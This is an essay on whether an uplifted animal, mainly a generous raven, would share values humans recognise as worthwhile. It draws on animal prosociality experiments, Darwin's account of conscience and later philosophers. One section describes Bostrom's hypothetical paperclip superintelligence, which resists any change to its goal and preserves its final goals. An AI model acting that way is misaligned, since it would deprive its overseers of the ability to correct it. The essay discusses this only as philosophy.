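# Would an enhanced nonhuman animal mind share values that humans recognise as worthwhile?

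## What does the question mean?

An enhanced animal is a nonhuman animal, or a mind derived from one, that has gained intelligence at or above the human level. Science fiction writers and bioethicists use the term "uplift" for deliberately raising a species' intelligence, which nobody has yet done. The question is what such a mind would care about, and whether humans would consider those values worthwhile. Biologists can provide evidence about the dispositions an enhanced animal would start with by studying living social animals. A disposition is a stable tendency to feel or act in a certain way, such as feeding a hungry companion. What would happen to these dispositions in a much more intelligent mind is mostly a matter for argument.

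Horn, Bugnyar and colleagues (2020), in *Sex-specific effects of cooperative breeding and colonial nesting on prosociality in corvids*, tested whether ravens would feed their group-mates. They fixed a seesaw to the wire of an aviary. When a bird landed on a perch at one end, the board tipped and brought food within reach of any group-mate at the other end. The bird on the perch got nothing and had to stay there until a group-mate came, because the food moved out of reach when the bird left the perch. In one control condition the board held no food, and in another a fine net covered the food. Of the seven ravens that had learned to work the apparatus, one landed significantly more often when it could feed the others than in either control. That bird provided 21% of the food on offer to its group in the last two sessions.

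This raven is not typical. Its six companions did not pass the same test, and *Subadult ravens generally don't transfer valuable tokens to conspecifics* (Massen, Lambert and colleagues, 2015) reports that five of eight young ravens, given tokens that only a neighbour could trade for food, handed over none in the first experiment. One atypical bird is still enough for a thought experiment. Suppose that someone gives this raven human-level reasoning, and later a mind as far above the human one as the human one is above a raven's. It can now plan decades ahead, follow an argument, and wonder why it used to sit on perches for the benefit of others. It also brings the social background of a raven with it. Ravens live with rank hierarchies and social bonds, according to *Why are ravens smart?*, a review of field and laboratory work. They remember former group members for years, and whether they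 got on with them. They support others in fights, and they also interfere when other ravens are being friendly with each other.

The idea of such a creature is more than a century old. In H. G. Wells's novel *The Island of Doctor Moreau* (1896), a scientist uses surgery and torment to turn animals into parodies of people, who recite a Law against going back to animal ways. David Brin popularised the word "uplift" in a series of novels that began in 1980. His humans give uplifted dolphins and chimpanzees nearly equal civil rights, while older galactic species keep the creatures they uplift in indenture for a hundred thousand years. *What is "Uplift?"* (2009), by the Canadian bioethicist George Dvorsky, lists Wells's book and Olaf Stapledon's *Sirius* (1944) as forerunners. Dvorsky had already argued for uplift on moral grounds in *All Together Now*, written in 2006. That paper borrows a device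 from the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what rules people would choose for a society if they did not know their own place in it. Dvorsky adds that they should not know their species either. He argues that anyone who might turn out to be an ape among technologically advanced humans would want apes to have access to enhancement. James Hughes of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies made a related case to VICE, speaking of an obligation to help neighbouring species out of a "custodial relationship with humanity".

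No ape can consent to uplift, so Dvorsky infers consent. He thinks an ape that took part in Rawls's exercise as a free and rational chooser would arrive at the same principles as humans. Perhaps it would, but his argument assumes that a rational ape would care about roughly what rational humans care about, which is the question at issue here. His more practical suggestion, to uplift a few individuals and ask them whether the change was good, leaves that question open, and they might give unexpected answers.

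### Three kinds of enhancement

The answer depends largely on what the enhancers change. The narrowest intervention raises the raven's intelligence and leaves its motives alone. Intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the word in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The bird becomes far better at getting what it wants, but at least at first it still wants what a raven wants. Bostrom considers a similar case, a digital mind copied from a human brain. He thinks it might inherit the original's motives and keep some of them even after enhancement to a superhuman level. He also warns that the copying or the later enhancement could easily corrupt them. Both points seem to apply to a raven's brain.

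A broader programme would add language and an upbringing among people. Dvorsky treats the upbringing alone as "cultural uplift", and his example is a facility in Iowa where eight bonobos, close relatives of chimpanzees, went to live in 2005. They had eighteen rooms, art supplies, musical instruments and television, helped to prepare meals in a kitchen, and communicated through touch screens with more than 250 symbols. He reports that one of them, aged 25, could answer questions at the level of a three-year-old. The psychologist Thomas Suddendorf doubted that the apes would get much further, because they showed no grasp of syntax or of abstract ideas such as past and future. Biological enhancement might remove those limits. An ape with a human-level mind that grew up in such a house would then learn about fairness and kindness much as children do, from people who praised it for some acts and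 scolded it for others.

Enhancers could also redesign an animal's motives. Dvorsky worries about animals built for dangerous or degrading work and made unable to mind it. He calls these animals "happy slaves" and wants the law to ban their creation. The same techniques, if they worked, could produce a raven devoted to human welfare or to chamber music.

The question is hardest, and most interesting, for an enhanced raven whose motives humans have neither designed nor shaped through upbringing. If engineers successfully designed an animal's motives, their specification gives the answer. If humans raised the animal, any agreement between its values and theirs may simply result from good teaching. Without designers or teachers, the answer depends on what motives evolution gave a social animal and what a powerful mind would make of them. Charles Darwin was considering this case when he proposed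 that any animal with strong social instincts would acquire a moral sense once its intellect had developed far enough.

The case is an idealisation, though. Every raven grows up in some social environment, and *Early social environment affects attention to social cues in juvenile common ravens* found that this environment makes a difference. Researchers had hand-raised all the birds that Massen and colleagues tested and had trained them to swap bottle tops for dog food, so even the evidence about ordinary ravens comes partly from birds with a somewhat human upbringing. It is also unclear what leaving a motive alone would mean. The generous raven fed companions that it could see. Once it can think about ravens on another continent, its old motive does not determine whether they count as companions.

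### Three degrees of sharing

"Sharing values" is no more precise than "enhancement". On the most demanding reading, the raven would have to want the same things as humans, which it almost certainly would not. A raven wants carrion, a good nest site and its mate's attention, and greater intelligence would presumably help it get these before it gave it an interest in novels. "The same things" is also ambiguous. A raven that wants its own group to eat and a woman who wants her own family to eat have wants of the same form, but they want different individuals to be fed. Two ravens that both want the last carcass want exactly the same thing, and they fight over it.

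On a weaker reading, the raven only has to want things that humans can recognise as worthwhile. A person with no appetite for dead sheep can still see the point of feeding a hungry companion or staying faithful to a partner for life. Someone could read an enhanced raven's biography, share hardly any of its tastes, and still conclude that its life had a lot of good in it. This weaker reading is the relevant one when people ask whether a future controlled by nonhumans would contain anything of value.

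Another question is whether humans could live beside such a mind, which concerns conflict and has little to do with admiration. Breeding pairs of ravens, for example, are highly territorial, as Horn and colleagues note. An enhanced raven might love its mate and young in a way that any human parent would understand, and for their sake drive every human out of the valley or, with enough power, out of the country. Humans could recognise its values and still find it very hard to live near. If the raven instead lost its generosity and cared only for hiding food in ever more ingenious places, deep in a forest where nobody lives, humans could live beside it without trouble, though few would see much worth in its life.

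An exact match between an animal's values and human values can make things worse. Ravens and people both compete for rank, but few people would want a far more intelligent mind to love rank as they do.

Some agreement with humans is too easy to reach to count on any of these readings. Bostrom separates final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, from instrumental ones, which it pursues because they help with something else. Almost any capable agent has an instrumental reason to stay alive and to keep its present final goals, because both help it achieve those goals. An enhanced raven that looked both ways before crossing a road would be behaving like a human, but also like nearly any other possible agent that plans. The relevant comparison is between the final goals it wants to survive for and those that humans recognise as worthwhile.

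### Why a trait evolved and what moves the animal

We can explain in two ways why the raven landed on the perch. The first is that birds with this sort of tendency left more descendants than birds without it. The second is what this bird saw, felt or wanted that morning. Biologists call the first kind of explanation ultimate and the second proximate, but function and motive are plainer words.

The primatologist Frans de Waal (2007), in *With a Little Help from a Friend*, argues that people often confuse why a behaviour evolved with what motivates an animal to perform it. According to the usual theories, helping evolved because it benefited relatives, who carry the same genes, or partners who would return the favour. Many conclude from this that animals help "for selfish reasons". But an animal cannot act for the sake of a benefit it does not foresee, and most of these benefits come late,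 if at all. De Waal compares helping to sex, which exists because it leads to reproduction. Animals, so far as anyone knows, are unaware of the connection, so offspring cannot be their motive. He uses the term "motivational autonomy" to mean that once a behaviour has evolved, its motive can be independent of the evolutionary goal.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, makes the same point about food in *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers*. A taste for sugar and fat helped human ancestors find scarce calories. The taste remains now that calories are plentiful and often harmful. People eat ice cream because they like it, not because they have miscalculated what would help them pass on their genes.

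A young raven that leads others to a carcass appears to be giving food away. Dall and Wright (2009), in *Rich Pickings Near Large Communal Roosts Favor 'Gang' Foraging*, describe how this can benefit the raven itself. Carcasses are rich but do not last, and pairs of territorial adults usually defend them. Juveniles that search separately and then recruit one another at the winter roost each benefit from what the others find. That would explain the habit even if young ravens felt nothing more than a liking for eating in company.

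So the enhanced raven need not have selfish aims, even if its generosity has a self-serving function. Suppose it studies evolutionary theory and learns that its generosity evolved because generous ravens left more offspring. It would have no more reason to stop feeding its friends than humans have to give up contraception when they learn that sex evolved for reproduction.

Helpful behaviour does not prove a kind motive either. Prosocial behaviour is defined as behaviour that benefits another individual, and the definition deliberately leaves out motives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly distinguishes two senses of "altruism". The broad sense covers a mother bear that risks her life for her cubs, without implying that she acts for their sake. The stricter sense requires acting for the other's sake. *Why help others?*, a review of work on rodents and young children, lists several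 motives that could produce the same helpful act: concern for the other, relief from one's own distress at seeing suffering, and the pleasure of social contact. Young jackdaws, small relatives of the raven, pass food from beak to beak, mostly after another bird begs. *Critical issues in experimental studies of prosociality in non-human species* notes that this fits a bird giving in to harassment. But the jackdaws also tended to hand over the food they liked better, and to share more with the birds they preened, which looks more like building a bond. The most generous raven in the first experiment by Massen and colleagues passed ten tokens to its partner, but it also moved five into the next compartment when no bird was there. Some of its giving may have been only an urge to get tokens closer to the table where birds traded them.

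The difference hardly matters in an ordinary raven, because the companion eats either way, but greater intelligence could make it matter a great deal. A bird that cares about hungry companions would use its intelligence to find more of them and feed them better. A bird that only wants the begging to stop could find quicker ways to stop it, including horrible ones. A bird that dislikes the sight of hunger could move to where it can't see hungry birds.

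### The arbitrary optimizer

The usual contrast to an evolved mind comes from writing about artificial intelligence. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) describes a superintelligence whose only goal is "something completely arbitrary", such as making as many paperclips as possible. It resists any attempt to change that goal and, without malice, eventually converts first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. An arbitrary optimizer is a powerful agent, like this one, that pursues a goal unrelated to anything humans value. It is the benchmark for asking whether an enhanced animal would at least be less bad.

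The example relies on what Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, the claim that in principle more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. He defines intelligence as skill at finding means to ends. That skill can serve any end, so being good at it does not favour one end over another. He allows some exceptions. A very simple mind might be unable to hold complicated motives, and an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

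Moral philosophers can object that a fully rational being would see that some goals are better than others. Bostrom replies that his thesis is only about skill at planning, not rationality in this richer sense. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to any that will fall on a Tuesday. The man may well be irrational, but he could still be a brilliant planner. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version of the thesis, first arguing that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals are physically possible.

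The thesis is about what is possible, though people sometimes read it as a forecast. It gives no reason to think that the enhanced raven would come to resemble the paperclip maker. Bostrom suggests that an intelligent alien, as a product of evolution, would probably care about food, injury and its offspring, and that one from a social species might also show loyalty to its group, resentment of free-riders and some concern for its reputation. An artificial mind need not care about any of these. If intelligence and goals are independent, greater intelligence alone would neither remove the raven's attachment to its companions nor extend that attachment to anyone else.

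The motives also differ in how they are organised. Bostrom argues that an agent with a single clear top goal will not choose to replace it, because doing so would make the goal less likely to be achieved. He doubts that this applies to humans, who have a jumble of competing drives, plans and ideals, and perhaps no top goal. A raven that feeds its companions, hides food from them and breaks up their friendships is surely nearer to the human case. If it became clever enough to examine its own motives, it would find that several of them conflicted and would have to decide which to follow.

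## Would any social animal develop a moral sense if it became clever enough?

In *The Descent of Man*, Darwin argued that "any animal whatever" with well-marked social instincts would "inevitably" acquire a moral sense as soon as its intellect was as well developed as a human's, or nearly so. He called this highly probable, and he counted the affection between parents and young among the social instincts. He argued that conflicts between an animal's motives would give it a conscience once it was clever enough to remember them. For example, a raven that feeds its companions and also hides food from them must sometimes act against one of its own motives.

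Hale (2021), in *Charles Darwin, sexual selection and the evolution of other-regarding ethics*, reads Darwin's *The Descent of Man* (1871) as an answer to Alfred Russel Wallace. Wallace had reached the theory of natural selection independently, but in 1869 he publicly doubted that it could explain the human mind and morality. Darwin derived the moral sentiments from social instincts, especially those of parents and offspring, which other species also have, whereas most earlier writers had derived them from self-interested reason.

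### How a conscience would form

Darwin begins by noting that a social animal already takes pleasure in company, feels some sympathy with its companions and does things for them. His evidence was mostly anecdotal. One correspondent had seen Indian crows feeding two or three blind companions, and a traveller in Utah had found an old, blind and very fat pelican that others must have fed for a long time. Darwin thought such cases too rare for a special instinct to have developed, so he attributed them to sympathy. He also recorded that herds expel wounded members or gore them to death, which he called "almost the blackest fact in natural history".

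The next step depends on memory, because a clever animal cannot help going over its past. Hunger passes once the animal has eaten and is hard to recall vividly, whereas attachment to companions is always present. Suppose the enhanced raven snatches food from its hungry mate. An hour later, it only faintly remembers its own hunger but is as fond of its mate as ever. When it compares the two feelings, it is dissatisfied, as animals are when they fail to satisfy an instinct, and it resolves to act differently next time.

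Darwin gives the example of a swallow. In late autumn, a mother's urge to migrate can overcome her attachment to her nestlings, and she flies off and leaves them to die. If she had "great mental activity", he writes, she would arrive in the south unable to stop picturing them dying of cold and hunger, and would feel an agony of remorse.

Language then lets members of a community tell one another how each ought to act for the common good, and their shared opinion becomes the main guide to conduct. That opinion can guide only an animal that cares what its fellows think, and Darwin attributes this concern to sympathy too. Finally, an animal that regularly follows its social instincts and its neighbours' wishes comes to do so by habit, without a struggle.

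### The hive-bees

Darwin argued that a clever social animal would acquire some conscience, but not necessarily ours. He compared this with the sense of beauty, which various animals have, though they admire very different things. In his extreme case, people grew up under the same conditions as hive-bees. Unmarried women would then think it "a sacred duty to kill their brothers", as worker bees do, mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering. A bee with a human intellect would still feel that it ought to have followed one impulse rather than another, and presumably it would feel guilty for sparing a brother.

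Frances Power Cobbe, a religious writer and social reformer, was appalled. In an essay that Lillehammer's *Methods of Ethics and the Descent of Man* quotes at length, she wrote that if Darwin was right, our moral sense is only the "provincial prejudice" of one little world, and better-informed people on Mars would smile at it. She had already told Darwin, after reading the advance sheets of his book, that his doctrine would mean the death of human virtue if people generally accepted it. In 1883 she recalled that Darwin had smiled in his usual kind way, and she still stood by her objection.

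Darwin replied in his second edition, in 1874, that he hoped few people's belief in the permanence of virtue had "so weak a tenure". He also took Cobbe to mean that such a duty would harm individuals, and answered that the bee's instincts had developed for the good of the community, which she had overlooked.

The philosopher Henry Sidgwick, reviewing Cobbe's essays in 1872, was more optimistic about the bees. He felt sure that a superior bee "would aspire to a milder solution of the population question". Darwin doubted it. By the accounts he had read, some human societies dealt with the same problem through the killing of baby girls, polyandry and promiscuity, so being far cleverer than bees had not always led people to milder solutions.

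Lillehammer points out that these replies are hard to reconcile. If the good of the community justifies the bees' behaviour, it would also justify infanticide wherever infanticide served the tribe, which Darwin probably did not want to approve. Darwin never explained when a change in circumstances justifies a change in morals, so he left Cobbe's challenge unanswered. The philosopher Richard Joyce agrees with her. Sidgwick had a better defence available, but it depends on there being moral principles that any sufficiently rational mind could recognise.

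Lillehammer notices that Darwin's example is also ambiguous. Darwin speaks of people in a hive's conditions, without saying whether they would have human instincts or a bee's. For an enhanced animal, the relevant instincts are the ones it inherited. Sidgwick's superior bee would need some motive for wanting a milder solution, such as fondness for its brothers, and it is far from obvious that a bee has one. A raven does have attachments to particular companions, and these could make it recoil from some of what it would otherwise do by instinct. Sidgwick's optimism therefore seems more reasonable for ravens than for bees, at least where the victims are birds the raven knows.

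### Whose good?

Darwin himself wrote that an animal's social feelings and services extend only to "those of the same association", and by no means to the whole species. He used this limit to explain why we feel much more sympathy for someone we love. Adam Smith had argued that the sight of another's suffering hurts because it revives memories of our own. Darwin objected that any sufferer would then move us about equally, whereas a friend's pain plainly moves us more than a stranger's.

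Darwin imagined an ape that could take a dispassionate view of itself. It might insist that it would risk its life for the other apes of its troop and take charge of their orphans, but it would have to admit that it could not comprehend disinterested love for all living creatures. An enhanced raven with only the kind of conscience Darwin described might similarly feel guilty about neglecting its mate but not about starving a stranger.

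Darwin expected sympathy to extend further as intellect grew. As small tribes joined into nations, he thought, "the simplest reason" would tell people to extend their sympathies to fellow citizens they had never met. After that, only "an artificial barrier" would separate them from the rest of humanity, and concern for other animals would come later still. His argument is weak here. The raven could work out that a distant stranger is as hungry as its mate, but it is less clear why that should trouble a bird whose sympathy depends on acquaintance. Darwin was less hopeful in a footnote, where he doubted that social instincts alone would ever have led anyone to love an enemy, and thought it had also taken reason, instruction and the love or fear of God. Enhancement would supply the reason, but someone would still have to instruct the raven.

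### Regret or conscience?

Memory can lead to remorse only if the social instincts outlast the motives that compete with them. That is plausible for hunger but much less so for hatred, which Darwin concedes may be the most persistent feeling of all. He says an early human would have felt remorse for failing to take revenge on an enemy, but hardly any for injuring one.

Darwin retells a colonial magistrate's story about an Aboriginal man in Western Australia whose wife had died of disease. The man believed he owed it to her to kill a woman of a distant tribe. The magistrate threatened him with prison for life, and for months the man grew thin and could not rest. Then he disappeared for more than a year and came back in good health. His other wife said he had killed a woman. The story is second-hand and the magistrate was hardly a neutral witness, but Darwin accepted it as a case of real remorse,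 and nothing in his theory rules it out. An animal could therefore feel remorse for showing mercy as well as for being cruel. Ravens care about rank as well as about their mates, so a raven with a human memory might most regret the fights it had backed out of.

It is also doubtful whether such a feeling is conscience. Darwin describes caged migratory birds that beat their breasts bloody against the wires. They are frustrated, but nobody supposes that they feel guilty. The remorseful swallow, unlike them, thwarted her own instinct, so she could feel regret. But people also regret selling a house too cheaply, without thinking they did something immoral. Several critics told Darwin that his theory might explain slight regret but could never explain soul-shaking remorse. He answered that remorse is to repentance as agony is to pain. This explains how the feeling could be so strong, but not how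 a bad feeling about a choice becomes the judgement that the choice was wrong.

Darwin's cousin Hensleigh Wedgwood thought the missing element was shame. In letters from 1871, presented by the Darwin Correspondence Project, Wedgwood calls shame the essence of conscience and describes it as an awareness of disapproval from a mind one respects. Darwin replied that he thought a good pointer, a dog that should stand still when it scents game, would be dissatisfied with itself after giving in to temptation and rushing at a hare. In the book he says that the word "ought" seems to imply only an awareness of some rule of conduct, whatever its origin, and that we even say a pointer ought to point. If conscience requires no more than this, the enhanced raven would almost certainly have one, and a paperclip maker that looked back on wasted steel might nearly have one too.

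Elsewhere Darwin sets a stricter standard, defining a moral being as one that can compare its past and future actions or motives and approve or disapprove of them. He saw no reason to think that any nonhuman animal could do this, so he did not call it moral conduct when a dog dragged a child out of the water.

Public opinion might turn regret into disapproval, since an animal that often hears others condemn an act can learn to condemn it in itself. But what its conscience forbids would then depend on what the others condemn, and habit would only strengthen the rules it learned. Darwin knew that these rules could be almost anything. He noted that many men had felt an agony of shame at refusing a duel, and that breaking the code of honour had often hurt more than committing a real crime.

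A single enhanced raven would have no community that could put its wishes into words, unless the raven took its opinions from humans. A fair test of Darwin's proposition would require enhancing a whole flock and leaving it alone.

### Must a moral animal reflect?

The Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard would object to Darwin's assumption that enough intellect brings a moral sense with it. Korsgaard (2004), in *Fellow Creatures*, separates intelligence from rationality. An intelligent animal learns from experience, as a puppy that has met a porcupine learns to see porcupines as things to avoid. A rational animal is also aware that it fears the porcupine and that the fear inclines it to run, so it can step back and ask, "But should I?"

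In a later lecture, *Reflections on the Evolution of Morality*, Korsgaard (2010) calls the moral form of this ability normative self-government, the capacity to do something because you think you ought to. She thinks biologists who find the beginnings of morality in animal altruism have focused on what animals are moved to do and paid too little attention to this kind of motivation. She credits Darwin with trying to explain it but finds his account unsatisfactory. In that account, a lasting instinct outweighs the memory of a brief one, but this leaves the animal with two instincts of different strengths, neither of which has authority over the other. She guesses that self-government began when animals turned their dominance instincts inward and came to rule themselves. Ravens have rank hierarchies, so they may have the instincts this would start from, but a raven that holds back because a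 higher-ranking bird might attack it need not think that it ought to hold back.

If Korsgaard is right, a raven could become a superb learner and planner without acquiring a conscience. But the raven in this thought experiment can also wonder why it used to feed its companions, which is close to asking whether it should. Korsgaard also does not define rationality as exclusively human. She believes that only humans have it on this planet, but treats that as an empirical question.

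The philosopher Mark Rowlands thinks that she and others ask for too much. In *¿Pueden los animales ser morales?*, Rowlands (2012) agrees that animals are not moral agents, because they are not responsible for what they do. He calls them moral subjects, which means that moral considerations motivate them at least sometimes. Animals feel these considerations as emotions with moral content, such as concern for a companion in trouble. In an interview, IAI's *Animal Morality*, he observes that humans sometimes work out what to do from principles but often help, without reflecting, because they care. He also doubts that reflection gives a creature as much control over its motives as philosophers claim, because whatever leads it to approve or reject a motive may be another unexamined disposition.

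Darwin would have sympathised with part of this. In an 1880 letter (Darwin Correspondence Project), he insists that a man who jumps into a river to save a life without a second's thought deserves more honour than one who deliberates and takes some satisfaction in the sacrifice.

Rowlands's middle category may not be tenable. *Letting Animals Off the Hook* poses a dilemma: if an animal really acts for moral reasons, it is hard to see why it should escape all responsibility, but if we weaken the meaning of "acting for moral reasons" enough to excuse the animal, little remains of the claim that it is moral. To avoid this dilemma, Schrynemakers (2022) suggests in *Animal Morality* that animals select among their motives unconsciously, which gives them enough control to act morally, but that they do not understand their reasons as reasons and so deserve neither praise nor blame.

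Most of this dispute concerns ordinary animals, not enhanced ones. On Rowlands's view the raven may already have moral motives, which a better mind would let it examine, whereas on Korsgaard's view morality would begin with that examination. Either way, the raven might endorse its old loyalties or give them up. Darwin expected such loyalties largely to survive. In an 1874 letter to the American philosopher Francis Ellingwood Abbott, he described social animals as under a kind of instinctive obligation not to kill one another habitually and, if they are mothers, to protect their young. He asked whether this obligation would not remain largely as instinctive as before when such an animal first became able to approve or disapprove of its own conduct.

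## Do primates and other mammals help one another?

Darwin's evidence for sympathy in animals came mostly from correspondents and travellers. Psychologists have since tested chimpanzees, monkeys and rats in controlled experiments, and their results conflict, partly because the experiments measure different things. Brocard, Berton and colleagues (2025), in *The perception of prosocial agents by chimpanzees and humans*, divide these experiments into two types. In a benefit-choice test, an animal chooses between actions that differ in what a partner gets. In an assistance test, an animal decides whether to help another individual that needs it. Animals generally help more in assistance tests.

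A chimpanzee that leaves its neighbour unfed may not care whether the neighbour eats, or it may care a little but fail to notice because its own food takes up all its attention. The difference matters for an enhanced animal because greater intelligence could well help it notice, but if intelligence and goals are independent, it would not make an indifferent animal care.

### Feeding a partner

In the usual benefit-choice test, two chimpanzees sit in separate enclosures and one of them can pull either of two bars. One bar brings food only to the chooser, while the other brings the chooser the same food and gives its partner an equal portion, so the chooser loses nothing by feeding its partner. A chimpanzee might pull the second bar just because more food lies on that side. Experimenters therefore repeat the test with the partner's enclosure empty, and they call the choice prosocial only if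 the chimpanzee makes it more often when the partner is present.

Silk, Brosnan and colleagues (2005), in *Chimpanzees are indifferent to the welfare of unrelated group members*, tested 18 adult chimpanzees at two sites (Science News, *Chimps indifferent to others’ welfare*). A partner's presence made no difference to what they chose. Vonk, Brosnan and colleagues (2008), in *Chimpanzees do not take advantage of very low cost opportunities*, found the same result in two populations.

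In 2011 the primatologist Victoria Horner and her colleagues replaced the bars with tokens and saw more generosity. According to The New York Times (2011), seven female chimpanzees each had 30 tokens, half in one colour and half in another. One colour earned food for the chooser only, and the other earned food for both animals. All seven favoured the generous colour, one of them in 66.7% of her choices, and they treated relatives no better than others. National Geographic's *Charity of the apes* gives the average as about 59% with a partner and 46% without one, a modest difference of about four choices in 30. Horner designed the experiment so that both animals could see how each choice affected them, which may be why her chimpanzees were more generous than Silk's.

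The question remained unsettled. The University of Birmingham's *Chimpanzees are 'indifferent' when it comes to altruism* summarises two later experiments in which chimpanzees could determine whether a peer got access to food. They showed no preference for giving or blocking access, so they appeared neither generous nor spiteful.

Chimpanzees may still care about others despite such results, because young children can fail the same kind of test. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature*, a review, describes a version that researchers gave to children, adults, chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys. Only the human adults gave unconditionally. The seven-year-olds chose generously only when they themselves got the better reward, and the chimpanzees were conditionally generous in a similar way. Both gave more after a partner had been generous to them. The five-year-olds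 did not choose generously, although children of that age plainly care about other people.

### Helping someone reach a goal

Warneken, Hare and colleagues (2007), in *Spontaneous Altruism by Chimpanzees and Young Children*, ran three tests of helping at a sanctuary in Uganda. In the first, two people struggled over a stick in front of a chimpanzee. One then put the stick out of the other person's reach but within the chimpanzee's. The person who had lost the stick either reached for it or only looked at it, and either offered a piece of banana in return or had no food. Thirty-six chimpanzees took part, nine in each of the four combinations, and they hardly knew the person they could help.

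The chimpanzees handed over the stick more often when the person was reaching for it, and offering them a banana made no difference. Of the 18 chimpanzees that saw somebody reach, 12 helped at least once, compared with 16 of 18 human infants aged 18 months in a similar test with a pen. The infants were also quicker. They gave 77% of their help in the first half-minute, before the adult began calling to them and looking back and forth between them and the pen. The chimpanzees gave 47% of theirs in that time, so about half of their help came after prompting.

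In the second test, 18 chimpanzees that had already helped had to climb to a raceway 2.5 metres up to fetch the stick, for no reward. They still helped, but now they did so as often when the person was not reaching for the stick as when the person was. Warneken and colleagues suspect that the chimpanzees had learned in the first test that the person wanted the stick.

The chimpanzees may have handed things to humans because humans had once rewarded them for it, so the third test used two chimpanzees and an unfamiliar problem. One wanted to get through a door to some food, but a chain held the door shut. The other was in a separate room and could release the chain by removing a peg. In control trials, the food was behind a different door that neither animal could open, so releasing the chain did not help. Nine chimpanzees were tested as helpers, always with unrelated group members. In the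 last two trials of each kind, they released the chain 89% of the time when it helped and 39% of the time when it did not. They did not beg for a share of the food afterwards.

Thirty-nine per cent is a high rate for help that served no purpose, though some of it may have been a response to recipients that went to the chained door anyway, as they did in almost half the control trials. Baseline tests by Warneken and colleagues made it unlikely that the chimpanzees were attracted to the apparatus itself. The sample of nine animals still leaves some doubt about the difference, but a chimpanzee had nothing obvious to gain from opening the door.

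Warneken and colleagues offer two reasons why chimpanzees help more in such tests than in benefit-choice tests. First, the chooser in a benefit-choice test is busy getting its own food, and chimpanzees compete over food. Second, the partner does nothing to show that it needs help, whereas a person straining towards a stick makes the need obvious. Other work supports the second reason. In *Chimpanzees Help Each Other upon Request*, Yamamoto, Humle and Tanaka (2009) gave one chimpanzee a straw when it needed a stick, and its neighbour a stick when it needed a straw. As the title indicates, the chimpanzees helped when asked. *The proximate regulation of prosocial behaviour* describes another test, in which chimpanzees could remove a peg to release a reward to a partner. They did so more often when the partner was present and actively asking.

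However, a visible need may not be enough when the helper's own food is involved. *Critical issues in experimental studies of prosociality in non-human species* lists a benefit-choice test in which the partner's reaching for the food had no effect. Together, the results suggest that a chimpanzee will often help another if it can see the need and its own food is not at stake. An enhanced chimpanzee could infer needs that nobody had shown it. It is unclear whether an inferred need would move it as an outstretched arm does, and many humans are not much moved by needs they only infer.

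Captivity may also hide some of chimpanzees' willingness to help one another. Brocard and colleagues note that captive chimpanzees do not depend on one another for food or safety, so losing a companion does not affect their survival. In *Altruism in Forest Chimpanzees*, Boesch, Bolé and colleagues (2010) studied chimpanzees in the Taï forest of Ivory Coast, where leopards hunt. They recorded 18 cases in which group members adopted orphans, which demands far more of the helper than picking a coloured token.

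### Do apes and monkeys prefer helpers?

Chimpanzees that rarely help others might still prefer individuals who do. Brocard and colleagues tested this with four zoo chimpanzees and 16 university students. Each watched 200 five-second clips of one individual doing something to another, ranging from grooming to hitting with a stick, and then touched one of the two on the screen. Thirty other people rated most of the clips on a six-point scale for how much the action benefited the recipient. With each extra point, viewers were just under three percentage points more likely to touch the individual who had acted. The researchers found no difference between the species and suggest that chimpanzees perceive helpful acts much as humans do but act on that perception differently.

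The evidence for this idea is thin. The estimate of the species difference ranged from about 16 percentage points in one direction to 11 in the other, so a sizeable difference could have gone undetected. Viewers were also more likely to touch individuals that moved more. And a chimpanzee that avoids touching an aggressor may dislike aggressors without valuing help.

Adult bonobos preferred hinderers to helpers in earlier experiments that Hirel, Meunier and colleagues (2025) set out to replicate in *Tonkean macaques do not prefer the helper or the hinderer*. The bonobos watched an animated shape with eyes trying to climb a hill. One character pushed it up and another pushed it down. Adults preferred the one that pushed it down, and they also preferred unhelpful human actors. The experimenters suggested that the hinderer looked dominant, and that dominant individuals make valuable allies. Consistent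 with this, bonobos in a further test preferred a shape that displaced another. If the explanation is right, an enhanced bonobo might recognise who was being kind but still prefer whoever seemed dominant.

Hirel and colleagues showed the same videos to 12 Tonkean macaques, an unusually tolerant kind of monkey. In 48 choices between paper cut-outs of the two characters, the macaques picked the helper 26 times and the hinderer 22 times, no better than chance. They had looked at the videos only about 40% of the time, and may not have connected the cut-outs with the characters. A large replication across many laboratories also failed to find a preference for helpers in human infants under ten months, which casts doubt on how much this method can reveal about any species.

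### The group service test

In most of these experiments, humans choose two animals and separate them from their group. House, Silk and colleagues (2014), in *Task Design Influences Prosociality in Captive Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)*, note that this removes ordinary features of social life, such as choosing a partner. The group service test keeps the group together. As in the ravens' seesaw test, one animal can deliver food to the others but gets none itself.

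Burkart, Allon and colleagues (2014), in *The evolutionary origin of human hyper-cooperation*, used a board on sloping rails outside the animals' cage. An animal could pull the board close by a handle, but the board slid away as soon as the animal let go. The food bowl was more than two arms' lengths from the handle, so another animal had to take the food while the first held on. Before the test, every participating animal had learned to pull the board for itself, with the bowl next to the handle. Each group then had five sessions of 70 trials with food in the far bowl and five control sessions without food. The score was the percentage of trials in which food reached a group member during the last two food sessions, counting only deliveries by animals that pulled significantly more when there was food to deliver.

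The experimenters ran one more test on the groups that kept delivering food. They covered the far bowl with fine mesh, or moved it beyond the end of the cage, so that the animals could see the food but not take it. Animals that pulled to feed the others should gradually stop, while those that pulled because they liked pulling or could not resist the sight of food should carry on.

Burkart and colleagues tested 24 groups from 15 species, including three groups of Swiss kindergarten children. Golden-headed lion tamarins, small South American monkeys, delivered food in 98.6% of the trials in their last session. Lion-tailed macaques and ruffed lemurs delivered none in their last two sessions, while a group of Japanese macaques made seven deliveries, six of them involving the dominant female's young daughter. The best predictor of a species' score was how much care infants receive from individuals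 other than their mothers, and the children fitted this pattern.

Among the nonhuman species, larger brains went with slightly lower scores, and even that weak relationship disappeared once the analysis took infant care into account. Some researchers had proposed that this kind of giving depends on intelligence, because an animal must understand what others want or hold back from taking the food itself. The result gives no support to the idea that greater intelligence by itself makes animals more generous, although a comparison between species cannot show what would happen if somebody made one animal more intelligent.

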